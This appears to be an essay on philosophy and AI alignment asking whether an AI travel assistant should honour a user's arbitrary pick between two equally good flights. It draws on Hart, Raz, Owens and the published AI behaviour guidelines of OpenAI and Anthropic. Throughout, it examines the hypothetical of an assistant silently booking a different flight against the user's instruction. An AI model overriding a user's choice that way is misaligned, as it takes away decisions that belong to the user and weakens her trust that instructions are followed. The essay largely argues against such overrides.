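The defender can accept this last point, since every assistant must serve somebody. On his view, she has authority only in the sense that the assistant counts her preferences and not her brother's. The easygoing manager who doesn't care whether anyone follows her picks is a harder case for both sides. If she picks the 9:00 and the assistant books her on the 9:05, the defender has to say it did nothing wrong, and many people would agree. Others would say she had a right to the 9:00 and didn't mind losing it.

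### Recording a pick and explaining an intention

Even if the assistant must store her pick separately from her preferences, this doesn't settle the older dispute about whether her mind contains an intention separate from her beliefs and desires. The assistant records only that she picked the 9:00. That record could be a line in a log of what she said, and it would be just as useful if her intention turned out to consist of a desire and a belief.

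Suppose she tells the assistant to toss a coin and book the 9:00 if it lands heads. The assistant can't work out from her preferences how the coin landed, so it has to record the result separately. That doesn't make the result a state of her mind. The assistant needs the record because what she wants booked depends on something her preferences don't determine, and that could be almost anything.

A reductionist can therefore accept everything said so far about the assistant, and need not object if a programmer adds a field marked "picked" to the assistant's model of her.

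Even if intention is a state separate from belief and desire, a person's intention to take the 9:00 doesn't by itself show that her assistant should follow her pick. A stranger in the next office may also firmly intend to take the 9:00, but that gives her assistant no reason to book him a ticket. Any reason the assistant has to follow her pick must depend partly on the relation between them.

### Where the authority of a pick could come from

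The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart introduced the idea of a content-independent reason to explain commands and promises. In his 1982 essay on commands and authoritative legal reasons, he observed that a commander may order many things that have nothing in common except that he ordered them, yet he intends his order to be a reason in each case. Hart added that a command is meant to be peremptory, which means that the recipient should treat it as closing the question instead of adding it to the other reasons and weighing them all again.

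Hart's description fits the flight case well. The manager's words are as good a reason for one flight as for the other, and she doesn't expect the assistant to reopen the comparison. But Hart only describes what kind of reason her words would be if they were one, and doesn't show that anyone should have such a reason.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argues that one person normally has authority over another if the second would better comply with the reasons that already apply to him by following the first person's directives than by relying on his own judgment. A doctor may have this kind of authority over a patient. An authoritative directive replaces the reasons it was meant to settle. On this view, the assistant can still take account of the fare cut, because it came after the manager's decision and so was not among the reasons that decision settled.

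Raz's justification supports following the user's choice of flight when she knows something about her needs that the assistant doesn't. The justification is weaker in an exact tie, because if the assistant already knows that she ranks the two flights equally, following her choice serves her no better than booking the other flight.

Both Raz and John Finnis also defend authority as a way to coordinate people. In *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), Finnis argued that a group can settle on one of several ways of acting together only if everyone agrees or someone has authority to decide. Ties make this need especially clear. Suppose a manager and her colleague want to travel together, two flights suit them equally well, and a different assistant books each seat. If each assistant picks a flight at random, the travelers end up on the same plane half the time. If both assistants follow the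 manager's pick, the travelers always do. Her pick is useful because it gives both assistants the same flight to book, even if that flight is no better than the other.

But coordination requires only that somebody decide and everyone else find out. The manager's assistant could book the 9:05 and tell everyone, and the colleagues would still travel together. Finnis and Raz can explain why an arbitrary decision should bind people once someone has the authority to make it, but they need a further argument for why the manager should have that authority over her own trip when her assistant could coordinate just as well.

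David Owens comes closer to an answer in *Shaping the Normative Landscape* (2012). He thinks people have an interest in authority itself, in having certain matters be up to them, and that this is not just an interest in things turning out well. He uses this interest to explain promises. If a friend promises to drive you to the station, it becomes up to you whether he does. If he breaks the promise, he wrongs you, even if you lose nothing because a neighbour happens to be driving there at the same time.

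On a view like this, an assistant that takes on the job of booking her travel gives her the say over which flight it books. If it books the 9:05 against her instructions, it wrongs her slightly, even though that flight is just as good. The view explains why the pick has to be hers, why she needs no reason for it, and why she can take it back. It also fits her saying "you pick", since someone who has a say can give it to someone else.

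One can doubt that anyone has much interest in controlling a five-minute difference she doesn't care about. Owens could reply that her interest is in being in charge of her own travel, not in each detail separately. If an assistant followed her only when she had reasons, she would be in charge only when it could understand the reason for her instruction. That seems a real loss, although it builds up over many trips and this one flight adds very little to it.

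### If only reliance and welfare matter

A sceptic can agree that the assistant should nearly always book the 9:00 but deny that her pick has any authority. Philosophers have argued similarly about promises. T. M. Scanlon, for example, explains the duty to keep a promise by the assurance that the promiser knowingly gave and the other person wanted. If nobody wants assurance, relies on the pick or would be worse off if it were ignored, the sceptic thinks the assistant has no reason to follow it.

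In his strongest case, the assistant books the 9:05 within a second of her speaking, corrects her calendar and tells her. She has made no plans, and she doesn't mind. He thinks anyone who still objects is relying on a habit that makes sense in other cases.

The sceptic can also explain the habit by pointing out that assistants are sometimes confident and wrong. Suppose that in 1 of every 100 cases where the assistant feels certain she is indifferent, she actually has a preference worth €30 to her. When the options seem exactly tied, overriding her gains her nothing and costs her 0.01 × €30 = €0.30 on average, so the assistant should follow her pick even if it cares only about her welfare.

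When the 9:05 becomes €2 cheaper, switching gains her 2 − 0.30 = €1.70 on average. But the assistant can also ask her first. If the question takes 20 seconds and she values her time at €30 an hour, asking costs her about €0.17. She then saves €2 if she is indifferent and keeps the 9:00 if she isn't, so asking gains her at least 0.99 × 2 − 0.17 = €1.81 on average. The sceptic's assistant therefore asks, as the deferential one does.

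The two assistants would act differently if they couldn't reach her. The sceptic's would switch for €2, while a deferential one might keep the 9:00, on the ground that she should be the one to trade her pick for money. It is hard to feel strongly about either answer when so little is at stake, so someone who thinks authority matters would do better to point to what happens if assistants routinely override picks. A manager whose assistant silently improved every arrangement by a euro or two would save some money, but she could no longer rely on any instruction being followed as given. The sceptic can count that as a loss of welfare too, because she would have to check everything. So he and Owens largely agree on how an assistant should behave, but disagree about whether a single harmless override wrongs her.

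### Definitions of alignment and the developers' rules

AI researchers use "alignment" for the problem of getting an AI system to act as the people it serves would want. Paul Christiano's *Clarifying "AI alignment"* (2018) defines an AI as aligned with a person if it is trying to do what she wants it to do. People call this intent alignment, where the intent is the AI's rather than the person's. An assistant that buys apples because it wrongly thinks she prefers them to oranges is still aligned in this sense, because it was trying to buy what she wanted.

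Whether the evidence-only assistant is aligned depends on what "wants" means. If she wants whatever she ranks highest, then she wants either flight, and an assistant that books the 9:05 is doing what she wants. If she wants the assistant to do what she has asked, then booking the 9:05 is not what she wants. Christiano said that what a person wants needs clarifying, and he counted that as part of the problem. A Buridan case shows why, because the two meanings give different answers even when the assistant has made no mistake about her tastes.

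Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject the idea that an AI should be aligned with preferences. They argue that preferences leave out much of what people value, and that people can be rational without being able to rank every option. They propose that an AI should instead meet standards that suit its role, such as that of a general assistant, and that the people it affects can agree on. One such standard could be to carry out harmless instructions without asking for a reason. The deferential assistant would then follow the manager's pick because that is part of its job, as it is part of a secretary's. A defender of preferences could answer that people would agree on this standard only because they prefer assistants that follow it. That may explain why the standard exists, but an assistant applying it would still have to look at what the manager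 picked.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its assistants to behave, on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explained that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection covers how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of "intentions and preferences". The distinction between the two matters here because a calendar entry for the 9:00 is evidence of what the manager intends, even if it is no evidence of what she prefers.

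OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions mainly by where they come from. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* give the order as root, system, developer, user and guideline, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* finds this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged in the October revision. Guidelines are defaults that a user can override, even implicitly. So if a model lists the earliest flight first or recommends the cheapest by default, a user who says "the 9:00" overrides that default and doesn't have to give a reason. The user's authority is largely content-independent, within limits that OpenAI and developers set.

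Mowshowitz also quotes a passage in which OpenAI warns models against privately deciding what someone "really" wants. A model may help a user reconsider, but it shouldn't treat a prediction of what she might eventually decide as a decision she has made. The assistant that books the 9:05 comes close to this, because it correctly predicts that she would have accepted the 9:05 and treats her as if she had. According to Mowshowitz, under the Spec the model should also check with the user about a new opportunity she might want, and a cheaper fare is a clear example.

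For larger tasks, the Spec requires an agent to agree on its limits in advance. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives the example of a model booking a business trip to London with a budget of $4,000 and 24 hours to arrange it. The model may not exceed these limits even if that would serve the user's interests. If the manager had agreed to the 9:00 as part of such an arrangement, a better deal on the 9:05 would be a reason for the assistant to check with her before switching.

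The rule about changes of mind matches the deferential assistant's. As Mowshowitz describes it, a later instruction replaces an earlier one from the same level of authority. If a user asks the model to stop her from ordering sweets on impulse and later orders a lava cake, the model checks with her once and orders it if she confirms. Mowshowitz would like users to be able to bind themselves more firmly than this. He has a point about sweets, since the user made the rule expecting to be tempted. Nothing tempts the manager away from the 9:00, so she has little reason to want anyone to hold her to it, unless she knows that she dithers and pays change fees.

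On Mowshowitz's account, the Spec asks models to follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction. When the manager says "the 9:00", the assistant should therefore book that flight, since doing so follows her words and still serves her purpose of getting to Brussels in the morning. The Spec could be misread in a tie like this because OpenAI doesn't want literal obedience. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that models should instead understand what users intend and value. The 9:05 would also serve the manager's purpose perfectly, so a model that considered only that purpose might conclude that either flight was faithful to her intent.

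Anthropic published a new version of its constitution for the Claude models in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). *Claude's Constitution* relies more on judgment than on rules, and describes helpfulness as care for people's "deep interests and intentions", as distinct from "naive instruction-following". The manager's deep interests don't favour either flight, but her intention favours the 9:00, so an assistant that cares about both has a reason to book it.

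Anthropic also wants Claude to treat people as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them. That supports following someone who has judged one option better for her, but the manager has made no such judgment. The version published in January fits her case better. Under it, Claude should respect a user's right to make decisions within her own life and purview, and that right covers arbitrary decisions as well as considered ones.

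In a passage of Claude's constitution that Mowshowitz quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic asks Claude either to help as well as it can or to make clear where it isn't doing so. By that standard, an assistant that booked the 9:05 instead of the flight she picked would at least have to tell her. It would still have overridden her choice, but she could reverse that while the booking can still be changed.

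The companies' models may not behave as these documents say they should. OpenAI said in October that its current models don't yet fully reflect the revised Spec, according to CNA. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests of how well models follow the Spec. A test for arbitrary picks would be easy to add. The experimenter would tell a model that a user is indifferent between two flights, have the user name one, and then make the other slightly cheaper. She could count how often the model asks, switches without asking, or keeps the pick, and swap the order of the flights to check that the model isn't just responding to position.

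### When she says "you pick"

If the manager looks at the two flights and says "you pick", she has made no choice for the assistant to defer to. The assistant could ask her again, choose one at random or apply a fixed rule such as "take the earlier flight".

Asking is worthwhile only if she is likely enough to have a preference she hasn't mentioned. With the earlier figures, there is a 10 percent chance that she has a preference worth €5, and a random pick would go against it half the time. Picking without asking would therefore cost her 0.10 × 0.5 × €5 = €0.25 on average, slightly more than the €0.17 that a question costs. But her saying "you pick" is evidence that she has no preference. If people with a preference say it only a tenth as often as people without one, the chance that she has a preference falls to about 1 percent, and the expected loss to about €0.03. Asking would then waste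 her time and hand back a decision she has just given away.

A random draw has an advantage when other people care about the result. Suppose rival airlines operate the two flights, and a thousand travellers who like both equally leave the choice to their assistants. If the assistants always take the first flight on the list, all thousand travellers will go to one airline, whereas random draws will send about five hundred to each. Airlines would also have less to gain from getting to the top of the list. A language model asked to "choose randomly" may still favour certain positions on the list, so the assistant should use a proper random number generator.

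A fixed rule is more convenient for her than a random draw. If she knows that her assistant takes the earlier of two equally good flights, she can plan around it before she sees the booking. If her colleague's assistant follows the same rule, they will be on the same plane, whereas two independent draws would separate them half the time. She can also change the rule if she comes to dislike it. For one person's flights, these benefits probably outweigh fairness to the airlines. An assistant that serves millions of people has more reason to randomise, and it can still use a single draw for colleagues who need to travel together.

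With either method, the assistant should record that she delegated the pick. Otherwise it may later mistake the results for her own flight preferences.

The manager can also take the decision back. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet, a payment feature its agent can use to shop or book hotels for a user. According to OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release*, the Filipino edition of its release notes, the user reviews the seller, the items and the total before authorising payment. If the manager saw the 9:00 on a similar review screen and asked for the 9:05 instead, the assistant's earlier pick would give it no reason to argue.

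Delegation is riskier when a person can't rank the options. Suppose she has offers from a law firm and an orchestra, and says "you pick" to an assistant that has helped her compare them. A coin toss would follow her instruction literally, but she may have meant that she was tired of thinking about it. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes a Model Spec example about job offers, in which the model may use priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it shows these assumptions and lets the person correct them. The assistant could say that the law firm fits what she has said about hours, and leave the acceptance letter for her to send. If she replied that she no longer cared about hours and still wanted it to pick, the assistant would have to decide whether "you pick" is enough to delegate a choice of career.
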